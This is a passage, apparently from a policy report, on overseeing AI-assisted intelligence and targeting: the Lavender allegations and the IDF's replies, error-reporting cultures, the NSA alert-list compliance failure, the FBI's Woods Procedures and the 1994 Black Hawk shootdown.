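Two sources said the army also allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without weighing each case. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and then rose again. The army approved strikes on senior commanders that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. An American general who had fought the Islamic State group said his forces had typically allowed no civilian deaths for a low-level commander and would have allowed up to 30 for Osama bin Laden.

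### What the Israeli army denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected most of this in its reply to the Guardian, which also published the officers' accounts. It said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the army uses no AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that procedure requires an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for every strike. A longer IDF account, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, updated October 2026), adds that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each identification before an operational commander decides on a strike, and that inclusion in the database can't be the sole basis for targeting anyone.

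Neither document gives an error rate or says how long the analyst's examination takes. Both mostly describe what the procedures require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts can be partly true. David Israel (2026) reported in *Israeli military rejects documentary's claims of deliberate civilian targeting* that the army, responding to the documentary, argued that the intelligence veterans in it had discussed only the early stages of a process that later involves lawyers, specialists in civilian harm and senior commanders. A 20-second check could be one step in that process. But B. said that only an examination of collateral damage remained after his check, and an officer counting the civilians in a house isn't checking whether the man on the list is a militant.

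Other points conflict directly. The army denies that its rules set automatic thresholds for civilian deaths. Yet Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) reports that the New York Times found officers could risk up to 20 civilians in each strike and 500 a day, and that the daily limit lasted only a few days. The army also says it doesn't try to predict who is a terrorist. That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data science centre described a tool that ranks people by their likeness to known militants and applies a threshold. By October 2026 the army was describing Lavender, in David Israel's paraphrase, as an AI-assisted system that helps to identify and prioritise potential targets, although its own website still called it a database.

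### What remains unverified about Lavender

The army hasn't published the sample or let outsiders examine the software. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concedes that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without full access. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately examined four digital tools used by the army and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That supports the officers' complaints about the data but doesn't confirm the 10% figure.

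The figures also differ in how many sources support them. Yuval Abraham, the reporter, says in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that when he has only testimony he wants at least three sources for a claim, and often four or five. Four sources gave him the figure of 37,000, and two gave the limits of 15 or 20 civilians. The figure of 20 seconds seems to come from B. alone, though several sources said that the target's sex was the only thing checked. The officers also disagreed about how long the mass strikes on junior militants went on. One said they happened only in the first week or two of the war, which would mean they ended at about the time the army is supposed to have approved the automatic use of Lavender.

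The documentary, which Abraham made with Rachel Szor, adds 24 anonymous witnesses, but it doesn't independently confirm the articles because it shares a reporter with them. Its claim that the army approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians rests on one interviewee, according to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*. The army says it has never approved anything close to that. Abraham answered in a television interview that the film-makers had verified the witnesses' identities and the cases they discussed, and that Guardian editors had access to the raw material (The Times of Israel, *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths*, 2026).

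The high limits on civilian deaths are currently the best supported of the three claims, because two newsrooms reported them. The 10% error rate is plausible but depends on an internal check that no outsider has seen. The 20-second figure comes from one man's account of his own work.

The published accounts give less detail on how the army treated officers who reported mistakes. B. recalled superiors shouting at his unit to bring more targets, so the unit was at least under pressure not to produce too few.

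### Cheating among American nuclear missile officers

An organisation can also do damage by tolerating no errors. In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which controls a third of the country's land-based nuclear missiles, had been sharing answers to a monthly proficiency test. Investigators found the cheating while looking into illegal drugs. They eventually identified about 100 officers as possibly involved and cleared nine.

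The pass mark was 90%, and few of these officers would have had trouble reaching it. Deborah Lee James, then the secretary of the Air Force, visited the missile bases and concluded that the officers had cheated to get 100%, because commanders used the scores to decide promotions. Even a passing score of 95% damaged an officer's career. The Air Force later removed nine commanders at the base, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

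Demanding perfection makes sense for the launch procedure itself, where a mistake could be catastrophic, but not for a monthly test meant to find out what people don't know. If many officers misunderstood the same step, their wrong answers would have shown their commanders what to teach. Instead the commanders got near-perfect scores. The Air Force said the cheating hadn't endangered the weapons, since crews also faced simulators and inspections. That may be true, but the test scores could no longer be used as evidence for it.

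The Air Force afterwards made the monthly tests pass or fail. Commanders could still see who fell short of the standard, but officers no longer gained anything by going from 95 to 100. A unit that reviews AI output could likewise use exercises to find out where analysts go wrong and keep the results out of their appraisals. If every mistake in an exercise counts against analysts, they have the same reason to compare answers that the missile officers had.

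### The Aviation Safety Reporting System and just culture

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what an air traffic controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

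The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to what is now the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details, looks for hazards and sends out warnings.

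The FAA won't fine a person or suspend their licence for a violation if they meet all of these conditions:

- They sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The protection is narrower than people often assume. The FAA can still put the violation on the person's record, and an airline that learns of it another way can still discipline its pilot. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. Nobody has isolated the system's contribution to safer flying, because much else in aviation improved over the same decades.

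Such a scheme does not protect deliberate violations, though people sometimes call it "no-fault". The British psychologist James Reason used the term "just culture" for an organisation in which people trust that they can report mistakes and know which behaviour remains unacceptable. The American safety consultant David Marx developed a version common in hospitals, in which managers console someone who made a slip, coach someone who took a risk without recognising it, and punish someone who knowingly ignored a serious danger. Managers can test a judgement by asking whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same. If so, punishing the individual won't prevent the next mistake.

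The drawback is that someone has to decide which behaviour was reckless, and Sidney Dekker, a writer on safety, argues that it matters a great deal who decides. The team leader responsible for keeping the voice-matching queue moving should not judge whether an analyst cut corners.

Protections modelled on NASA's may also not cover an analyst who reports the most important problems. If she writes that nobody on her shift listens to the recordings any more, she is admitting a deliberate breach of the rules, which the FAA's terms exclude, even though the other analysts in her job do the same. In a targeting unit, if officers treated a mistaken strike as the FAA treats a crash, the scheme would cover only the errors that someone caught in time. This is probably the right limit, since an army can't promise to overlook a possible war crime. The army could still learn a lot from near misses, as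 TWA could have from the United crew's report. Reports would also have to go to someone with the necessary security clearance and no stake in the unit's output.

### A unit that reports no errors

Suppose two units each approve 1,000 recommendations a month. Unit A makes one error every two months and reports 90% of its errors. Unit B makes 20 errors a month and reports 2% of them, because its commander humiliated the last analyst who admitted an error.

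On average, Unit A sends in 0.45 reports a month and Unit B 0.4. If errors arrive at random, the chance of a month with no reports is about 64% for Unit A and 67% for Unit B. A month with no reports is therefore very slight evidence that a unit is silent rather than reliable. Waiting longer doesn't help much. After a year, headquarters would expect about five reports from each unit, although Unit B has made 240 errors and Unit A six.

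The number of reports equals the number of errors multiplied by the share that people report. Headquarters sees only the product, so it can't work out either factor from the reports alone. Danish air traffic control shows how much the reporting share can change. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 that protected controllers who reported incidents, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, an increase too large for more errors to plausibly explain.

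Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, found the same problem in hospitals. She expected well-led nursing units to make fewer medication errors, but in her 1996 study the better-led units had higher recorded rates. She attributed this to their nurses feeling safer talking about mistakes. The study covered only eight units, so it is more a reason to be careful with error counts than proof that good leadership raises them.

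To tell Unit A from Unit B, headquarters needs information that doesn't depend on anyone admitting mistakes. It could have outsiders re-examine a random sample of 200 approved recommendations from each unit. They would find four errors on average in Unit B's sample, with less than a 2% chance of finding none, while Unit A's sample would most likely have none. Headquarters could also get this information by planting known errors in the queue.

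Re-examination works only if the outsiders can establish the truth, which is hard after a strike. They may not even be able to tell which system was involved. According to Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, when the Pentagon was pressed about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it answered that it wasn't possible to determine whether AI had been used. An error that nobody can connect to a system won't appear in that system's error rate, however honest the staff are.

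### Whether a useful system must be allowed some error

Any system that works from uncertain evidence will make mistakes. An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the software flags someone, but the software will then miss more of the people it was meant to find, and the only way to guarantee no false alarms is to flag nobody. A rule that forbade all error would also rule out human analysts, who make mistakes too. B., an Israeli officer, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so an army has to accept the software's margin of error.

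The argument is correct in general, but it justifies a particular error rate only under certain conditions.

Someone must have measured the error rate as people actually use the system, with the same threshold and the same kind of population, and the rate must compare well with a realistic alternative. The Israeli army told the Washington Post, in a story that the NZ Herald carried, that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. That could hold for a task that analysts were already doing. But according to +972's sources, the army had previously chosen only senior commanders for strikes of this kind, a few dozen people whom analysts could check individually. If that is right, Lavender allowed the army to do something it couldn't have done by hand, rather than making an existing task more accurate. A 10% error rate would mean four or five mistakes in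 a list of a few dozen, but it meant thousands in a list of 37,000.

A high error rate is also easier to accept when somebody can catch or undo the mistakes. A false match on a watchlist does less harm if an officer at the airport listens to the recording again before anyone detains the traveller. If the officer treats the match as settled, the organisation has to judge the software as though nobody checked its matches.

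Hudson points out that the law of war requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to verify each target. A low error rate across a list doesn't satisfy this requirement, which applies to each person about to be attacked. The law doesn't require certainty, and the Israeli army is right that the law judges commanders on what they knew before the strike, not on hindsight. But a commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong, and who could check the name in front of him, can't skip the check because the other nine are right. Whether he has time to check depends partly on how many names his superiors decided to put on the list.

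Finally, the organisation needs to decide in advance what error rate would make it stop. Otherwise it accepts whatever rate the system produces, and Hegseth's statement that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment could justify any figure. Hudson wants Congress to require a temporary suspension of an AI targeting system in comparable missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, with an independent review and a public explanation. An army could object that an enemy might invent such evidence to get a useful system switched off, or that a suspension during a battle could get its own soldiers killed. A narrower rule would meet part of that objection by stopping only planned strikes, which can usually wait, and keeping the system in use for defence. The rule could also use a measured error rate as the trigger, provided the people who know about the errors can report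 them safely.

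## Secrecy and divided knowledge

Protecting people who report errors helps only if somebody can recognise an error. Suppose an archivist in the voice-matching agency knows the reference recording is eleven years old, an engineer knows the software does badly on old recordings, and the analyst knows only the score. All three could safely report a problem, but none of them knows enough to recognise that the score may be unreliable.

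### Structural secrecy, concealment and classification

Division of labour, hierarchy and specialisation keep information from the people who need it without anyone hiding it on purpose. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this structural secrecy in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster. In deliberate concealment, a person knows a fact and knows that someone else is entitled to it, but withholds or misstates it. Lawful classification restricts information because its release would damage national security. American rules forbid officials to classify information to hide a breach of the law or avoid embarrassment.

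One way to distinguish structural secrecy, classification and deliberate concealment is to ask whoever holds the information a direct question. Under structural secrecy, the person answers and is often surprised that nobody asked before. Someone protecting classified material checks the questioner's clearance first. Someone concealing a fact evades the question or lies.

In an intelligence agency, each kind makes the others worse. Classification works on a "need to know" basis, so an official has to decide in advance who needs a given fact. But the archivist's fact matters only when somebody combines it with the engineer's, and an official who has seen neither can't predict that. Compartments therefore produce structural secrecy even when everyone applies the rules honestly. They also help anyone who wants to hide something, because colleagues are used to not being told things. Once a mistake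 comes out, an official who concealed it can plausibly claim to have been as confused as everyone else.

Compartments protect an agency's sources, because a single spy could expose all of them if every employee could read everything. But people can easily imagine the harm from a leak, and they usually don't notice the harm from keeping related facts apart until something goes wrong.

### Turner's account of how disasters build up

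In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the sociologist Barry Turner used public inquiry reports on three disasters to study how organisations miss warnings. In one of them, the 1968 crash at Hixon in Staffordshire, an express train hit a very long road transporter on an automatic level crossing, killing eleven people. The railway knew that a train would arrive 24 seconds after the warning lights started, and the haulier knew how long and slow its vehicle was, but nobody combined these facts to work out that the transporter couldn't clear the track in time. This was despite the haulier having complained to the railway after an earlier incident at another crossing.

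Turner called the time before such a disaster the incubation period. Events that contradict the organisation's beliefs about its hazards pile up, and people overlook or misread them until one more event sets off the disaster. He argued that officials miss these events because they hold rigid beliefs, dismiss complaints from outsiders, struggle with information in complicated situations, and are reluctant to fear the worst. Sometimes they concentrate on a "decoy", a visible problem that distracts them from a more serious one. The retrospective *Barry Turner* quotes his argument that powerful groups decide which hazards count, so the official definition of a danger may differ from that of the people exposed to it.

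US agencies' handling of intelligence before the attacks of 11 September 2001 fits this pattern. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had transcribed seven calls from the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar to a safe house in Yemen. He was in San Diego, but the intercepts lacked the caller's number, so NSA analysts concluded that he was abroad, according to the Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009). The CIA had known since early 2000 that he held an American visa, but didn't put him on a watchlist until August 2001. Press accounts of the Minab strike also mention a database that was cut off from others.

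Turner started from disasters and traced their causes, so he couldn't tell how often warnings are scattered across an organisation without a disaster following. His account is more useful as a guide to where to look, and it closely matches what happened in a programme that the government defended by citing the al-Mihdhar case.

### The NSA's telephone records

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first allowed the NSA to collect telephone companies' call records in bulk. The records included the numbers involved and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The great majority concerned people who were not under investigation, and the government could not otherwise have lawfully collected them in bulk.

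The court therefore allowed analysts to search the archive only from a number for which they had facts supporting a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist organisations. A number that met this standard became a "seed". Software listed every number in contact with the seed, then the contacts of those numbers, and then the contacts of those contacts. If each telephone had 40 contacts and none overlapped, a single seed would reach 65,640 numbers, so the choice of seed mattered a great deal.

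Before the court's first order, the NSA had built an automated "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. After the order, it compared the list every day with the incoming call records. If a number on the list met the standard, a match could start an automatic search of its contacts. If not, the match went to a supervisor, who decided whether there was enough suspicion to go further. A person therefore reviewed these numbers only after the software had run them against the records, and the court's order didn't permit that.

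This was automation, not AI in the modern sense. The software looked up numbers in a list without learning from data or estimating probabilities, and an engineer could have explained the rule in a few sentences.

On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, but only 1,935 of them (11%) had met the standard. The NSA had been telling the court that all of them had. Its first report, in August 2006, said the list held 3,980 numbers, and its December 2008 report said it held 27,090 as of early November. Both figures actually came from the agency's register of approved numbers, which was a different list. Anyone who had seen both lists could have spotted the mistake.

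### How the wrong description survived

The NSA's director, Lieutenant General Keith Alexander, gave the fullest explanation in a sworn declaration attached to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009). The court's order restricted access to "archived data". At the NSA, that phrase normally meant data in the store that analysts search, not data still on its way there. The engineers and lawyers who set up the alert list therefore believed the suspicion rule didn't apply to the list.

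An NSA lawyer then wrote the first report to the court and mistakenly described the whole list as approved. He relied on colleagues to catch factual mistakes, asking them to check that everything in the report was "absolutely true". The main operational reviewer saw that the draft left out part of the list, but thought the description was legally correct, partly because the lawyers had written it and had approved the procedures. Staff repeated the passage in similar form in every later report until December 2008.

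Alexander listed eleven people at the agency who knew, or may have known, before 9 January 2009 that the list mixed approved and unapproved numbers. Five of them were on the distribution list for the reports that described it incorrectly, though he cautioned that they hadn't necessarily read them. He also said "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

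The court had ordered three offices inside the NSA to review the programme: the inspector general, the lawyers, and the compliance office of the directorate that ran it. All three concentrated on whether analysts were searching the archive properly. Turner wrote that organisations coordinate by getting decision-makers to agree that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration", and here the reviewers had all adopted the operators' idea of where the risk lay. Searches of the archive did need checking, but they acted as a decoy, drawing attention away from a larger breach in the data coming into it.

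The mistake came to light on 9 January 2009, when Justice Department lawyers visited the NSA for a briefing and asked how the alert list worked. They had attended at least eight earlier sessions on the programme, and as far as the NSA's records show, the issue had not come up. This time somebody described the process, and by 14 January the agency had largely confirmed their suspicions in writing. The department told the court the next day.

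The quick answer suggests structural secrecy more than concealment. Alexander said he had found no sign that anyone had tried to mislead the court, and the department argued against contempt proceedings on that basis. But he was reporting on his own agency, and the released papers contain no independent inquiry into who knew what.

### What the court did

Judge Reggie Walton rejected the NSA's reading of "archived data". In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), dated 2 March, he wrote that it "strains credulity", because the agency decided when to archive a record and so could have made the suspicion rule optional.

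He also described failures unrelated to the alert list. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts unknowingly searched the call records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that analysts had to confirm they were accessing these records. One analyst failed to install the new version, and two others searched with 280 unapproved numbers after the change. On 18 February 2009, engineers found a second automated tool that had been breaking the rule since 2006.

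Walton concluded that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". He said the court had to rely heavily on the government to monitor such a large programme, and he no longer had confidence that officials were doing their utmost to comply. He was also not much impressed by the programme's results. The government cited 275 reports to the FBI and gave three preliminary investigations prompted by them as examples of their value.

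But he let the collection continue, since the government insisted that it was vital to national security. He barred analysts from the data unless the court approved each search, with an exception for imminent threats to life. He also ordered the NSA to report on its review of the whole system and to show by testing that its technical repairs worked.

The review found more violations. Analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had been able to see search results that still contained Americans' details, which the rules required the NSA to remove. In its August report, the Justice Department blamed several causes, including "a lack of shared understanding among the key stakeholders" about the full scope of the system. In September the court lifted the case-by-case requirement. That month the NSA told the court about further mishandling (Homan and Kincaid, 2014), and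 in November Walton found that its reports gave too little information to settle his concerns, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of American court cases.

The court's remedy worked better than anything before it because it made the NSA examine the whole system, not just the part that had gone wrong. But Walton could impose it only after the Justice Department had asked the right question. His order became public on 10 September 2013, more than four years after he signed it (ACLU, *Order from the Foreign Intelligence Court*, 2013).

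### Patrols, alarms and the intelligence committees

In 1984 the American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways Congress can oversee the executive. In "police patrol" oversight, members or their staff check a sample of an agency's work for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to find out what an agency is doing and to complain, and then acts on their complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, because on patrol they would spend most of their time on work where nothing is wrong, while alarms direct them to problems that voters care about.

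Oversight that relies on complaints works only when people know they have been harmed. A company that loses a permit knows at once, but people whose telephone records the NSA had compared with the alert list had no way of finding out, and neither do people on a secret watchlist. Classification therefore removes most of the people who would normally complain. That leaves inspections, and inspectors in a secret agency see mainly what the agency shows them. In the NSA case, information had to pass from engineers to agency lawyers, then to the Justice Department, the court and Congress. Each relied on the one before, so a mistake at the start reached all of them.

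In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the American political scientist Amy Zegart argued that Congress has little reason to oversee the intelligence agencies well. Few voters or interest groups reward a member for work on intelligence, and most of that work is secret. House rules limit how long members may serve on the intelligence committee, so many leave around the time they have learned the subject. Other committees hold most of the power over budgets. Zegart puts much of the blame on Congress itself, which wrote these rules and could change them. Better access to secrets therefore wouldn't be enough, because members also need the time and a motive to use it.

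The Dutch system shows what active inspection can achieve with better access. The CTIVD, which reviews the country's two intelligence services, may look directly into their computer systems. In February 2022 it reported on the services' use of commercial tools that automatically search many sources at once, including leaked data. The services had relied on a general legal power to consult open sources. The committee concluded that this power gave citizens too little protection when the tools could reveal so much about them. Few members of the public could have complained, because hardly anyone outside the services knew which tools they used. But the committee could examine only what Dutch law allowed, and it could not fully examine what suppliers put into their products.

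### What AI adds

An NSA engineer could in principle have read all of the alert list's code, but the company that supplies an AI system holds some of the knowledge about it. The supplier knows what data it trained the model on, how the model did in tests and what changed in the latest version. The agency knows which recordings or images it feeds in and sometimes learns whether the answers were right. Anyone trying to find out why the model fails on old recordings needs both kinds of information, but the supplier may protect what it knows as a trade secret, and the agency usually has to classify the rest. Frequent updates make this worse. If an agency installs each new model within 30 days of release, as the Pentagon now intends, an inspector who learns how one version behaves may find that analysts are already using the next.

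Uncertainty also tends to disappear as information moves up a hierarchy. In 1958 the American organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption", in which people pass on their conclusions without the evidence. The voice software might give a score of 0.93 on a poor recording. The analyst writes "probable match", her team leader's summary lists the man among the matches, and a briefing for the minister reports that he telephoned an arms dealer. Nobody has lied; each writer has only shortened what came before. If the briefing rests on three separate matches, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is only 86%, but the briefing gives the minister no probabilities.

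Human analysts have always dropped caveats when they summarise, and intelligence agencies use standard phrases for probability to limit this. Software that writes summaries can add to the problem. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared summaries of scientific papers by ten language models with summaries written by people. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to generalise beyond what the research supported. Newer models may do better, and the finding may not apply to intelligence reports. Still, a minister who reads a machine's summary has no human author to ask how certain its conclusions are.

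AI also makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone used it. When the Pentagon answered that it couldn't determine whether AI had played a part in the 2024 strikes in Iraq, the claim was not absurd. A vision model might flag a building in March, an analyst might add it to a target list in April, and a planner might pick it from the list in June. The planner can honestly say that he used no AI. An investigator who wants to know better has to establish:

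1. which target record the planner used;
2. who or what first proposed the target;
3. which software was involved, and which version of it;
4. which threshold and settings were in force that day;
5. what data went in;
6. what the reviewer saw on the screen.

Different offices, and sometimes a company, hold these records. If each record has a 90% chance of surviving in usable form, independently of the others, the chance that all six survive is about 53%. The investigator also needs permission to enter every compartment involved. Outsiders can't tell whether a ministry is unable to reconstruct the decision or unwilling to explain it, so poor records protect officials whether or not they have something to hide.

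### Whether cleared inspectors can make up for secrecy

Intelligence officials can reply that secrecy excludes the public but does not prevent oversight, because inspectors with full clearance work inside the agency. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, defended the NSA's record this way in *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence* (2013), writing that several oversight and management processes had worked as designed and uncovered the problems.

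This argument has some merit. People inside the government found the faults, and the NSA's own staff found the second tool after their director ordered a full review. Inspectors can also examine things that journalists and courts will never see. In April 2006, before the programme began, the NSA's inspector general suggested that the court's order should spell out how the alert process worked. If the operational staff had followed this advice, the judges would probably have seen the problem at the start.

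They didn't take it, and later that year the inspector general's office reviewed the programme's controls and called them "adequate". Its staff had examined searches of the archive but not the alert list, because the operational side had told them in writing that every number on it was approved. They had the clearance to check this but saw no reason to. Clapper's "as designed" is too favourable, since the alert list ran for more than two years after the review before an outsider's question exposed it.

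The check would have been easy. In January 2009, 11% of the numbers on the list were approved, so an inspector who looked up three of them at random in the register would have had a 99.9% chance of finding at least one unapproved number. Besides a clearance, she would have needed direct access to both the list and the register, and the habit of checking what colleagues had told her.

Oversight also depends on the overseer's independence. Until 2014 the NSA's director chose the agency's inspector general. Congress then made the post a presidential appointment that requires Senate confirmation. This gives the inspector general more independence from the director but, as the dismissals of inspectors general in January 2025 showed, not from the president.

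An inspector of AI systems would need, as well as a security clearance, enough technical skill to recognise when a model has drifted, and a contract that obliges the supplier to hand over its test results.

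## How practice departs from written rules

An inspector with full access who compares what staff do with what their rules require will nearly always find a gap, because nobody can write a rule that fits every shift. The gap can arise through decoupling, practical drift or normalisation of deviance, and an inspector who confuses these causes may recommend the wrong fix.

### Decoupling, practical drift and normalisation of deviance

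The American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling, in which an organisation keeps a formal procedure for legitimacy but does the work another way, in a 1977 article on why organisations adopt such procedures. A hospital or a government agency needs the support of outsiders such as legislators and courts, and wins it partly by having the procedures they expect of a proper organisation, even when those procedures get in the way of the work. Its managers avoid looking too closely, since a real inspection would expose the difference between procedure and practice. The US Army's false training reports fit this description, because headquarters went on demanding figures that its own staff didn't trust.

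Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, defines practical drift in *Friendly Fire* as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". In his account, each unit makes small, sensible changes to fit its own daily work, and nobody decides to change the organisation's rule. A crew that skips a radio check does so on purpose, but it doesn't intend the gap that grows when several units adapt in different directions. Bisbey (2014) is therefore only half right to call this adaptation unintentional in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*.

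Diane Vaughan's normalisation of deviance is a more formal process. People notice and examine a departure from a standard, then come to accept it because nothing has yet gone wrong.

| | Do the people involved know that they depart from the rule? | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Usually, and often the people who receive the reports know too | Complete forms with no trace of the work behind them; files that staff put together when they hear of an inspection |
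| Practical drift | They know their own habit but may think it is the rule, and they don't know other units' habits | Units that describe the same rule differently; newcomers who learned the habit from colleagues and never read the text |
| Normalisation of deviance | They know about the anomaly but believe they have dealt with it properly | Dated waivers and risk assessments in which the limit moves after each uneventful case |
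| Misconduct | Yes, and they hide it | Altered records, private gain, or different behaviour when someone is watching |

Real cases seldom fit a single row of the table. Someone in a decoupled organisation can also be lying, so finding one of these processes doesn't rule out individual misconduct.

### The FBI's accuracy files

Before the FBI can wiretap an American as a suspected foreign agent, it must persuade the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that it has probable cause. The judges hear only from the government, and the target rarely gets a chance to dispute the facts later. In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded in 2001 with the Woods Procedures, named after an FBI lawyer who helped develop them.

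The agent in charge of a case must keep a file with a document to support every factual statement in the application. If the agent writes that the target travelled on a certain date, the file should contain something like a plane ticket or a car rental record (KPBS, 2020). The agent signs a form to say that the file is complete, and a supervisor checks the file and signs the same form. Lawyers from the FBI and the Justice Department later recheck a small number of applications.

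Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general (not the Horowitz of the aircraft experiments), sent auditors to eight FBI field offices to examine 29 applications. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reported that the FBI couldn't find the files for four of the applications and didn't know whether three of those files had ever existed. The auditors found unsupported or inconsistent statements in all 25 of the other applications, with an average of about 20 problems in each and about 65 in the worst.

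A statement may be true even if the file contains no document to support it. The FBI searched its other records and found support for 209 statements that lacked proper support in the file. The Justice Department then told the court that the 29 applications also contained 209 errors. It considered four of them material, meaning they could have influenced the judge. In one, the agent wrote that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that the target had said so to provoke the police. These figures come from the final report, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021).

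The strongest evidence of decoupling is how the FBI handled its own checks. Internal reviews at the same eight offices had covered 42 applications and logged about 390 problems in 39 of them. Headquarters tracked whether field offices had done their reviews, but nobody there analysed the findings. Offices also knew in advance which application the reviewers would look at, so they could collect documents beforehand. Usually, the only sign that a supervisor had checked a file was the signature. When the FBI later counted its files, it found that at least 183 of more than 7,000 were missing or incomplete. It told the court that it had accounted for all of them, but did not say how many its staff had needed to rebuild.

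Other parts of the case look more like drift. The FBI must renew each application every 90 days, and its policy requires agents to verify every statement again. Some agents openly told the auditors that they checked only the new statements because they had checked the old ones the first time, and they seem to have thought this was reasonable. In one case the same errors passed into every renewal. The absence of some files may not have broken any storage rule, because the policy required agents to create a file but did not specify how long to keep it.

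The FBI replied that the errors were mostly trivial. In the first 14 applications it reviewed, it found 64 problems in about 2,651 factual statements, a rate of 2.4%, and judged only one of them material. The Justice Department concluded that none of the errors in the 29 applications had undermined the court's decisions. Although the department was assessing its own work, these findings are a fair defence of the applications. They are a weaker defence of the procedure, because 124 of 201 errors that the FBI had described as minor were more than spelling mistakes or wrong dates. The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgement rather than at random, so the results do not give an error rate for the whole bureau.

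A log of AI approvals that holds only names, times and decisions, like the voice-matching agency's, has the same weakness as these signed forms.

### The shooting down of two Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. An American-led coalition was keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the area to protect the Kurds. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), it happened like this:

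1. The helicopters, which were carrying officials from several countries, flew into the zone before the fighters had searched it. The rules kept all other aircraft out until fighters had swept the area by radar.
2. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directed the coalition's flights, knew that the helicopters were there. The fighter pilots didn't, and the day's flight schedule listed the helicopters only "as required", with no times.
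3. The fighter pilots detected two unknown aircraft and reported them to the AWACS twice, but nobody there mentioned the helicopters. The helicopter crews couldn't hear the conversation because they were on a different radio frequency.
4. The fighters' electronic identification equipment didn't confirm that the helicopters were friendly. Later analysis couldn't establish why.
5. Each pilot flew past once, at a speed and distance from which he was unlikely to see any markings. The lead pilot took the helicopters for Iraqi ones. His wingman radioed "Tally two", and later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters.
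6. Each pilot fired one missile. All 26 people on board the helicopters died.

Snook explains the shooting as practical drift. Planners write rules for the worst day, when each unit's safety depends on what the others do. On most days the units barely affect one another, so the full rules seem wasteful and each unit trims them to suit its work. In his account, helicopter crews had become used to flying in ahead of the fighters and staying on the radio frequency meant for the journey there. This caused no harm while the fighters and helicopters rarely met. When they did meet, the fighter pilots were still relying on a written rule that the helicopter crews had stopped following, and under that rule any aircraft ahead of the fighters should have been hostile.

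Practice at an intelligence agency could depart from the written rules if analysts began to read a language model's summaries instead of the original intercepts. The summaries are fine for routine work, but the office that approves arrests may still believe that an analyst has read every intercept. Each office can defend what it does, yet an arrest could be approved on the basis of that mistaken belief.

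But drift doesn't explain everything about the shooting. The fighter pilots were supposed to report any unidentified aircraft to an officer on the AWACS who had the authority to stop an attack. An adviser to the accident investigators told GAO that doing so "may not have been common practice", which sounds like drift. About a week earlier, though, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored that officer's order to break off an intercept, and the director of operations had told the fighter squadron's representative at a meeting that the rule stood. GAO couldn't confirm that the wingman, who commanded the squadron, was at the meeting. Officials said the incident was well known among the fighter crews. If so, the two pilots had a recent reminder, and indiscipline is the more natural explanation for their failure to report to the officer. Officials also told GAO there was no need to hurry, and one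 thought rivalry with F-16 pilots may have played a part.

An Air Force task force blamed two individual failures, the AWACS crew's inaccurate picture of the area and the pilots' misidentification. The military investigated 14 officers but court-martialled only one, who was acquitted. Drift explains well why the helicopters were somewhere the pilots didn't expect them, but not why each pilot took only one look.

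### The O-ring decisions before Challenger

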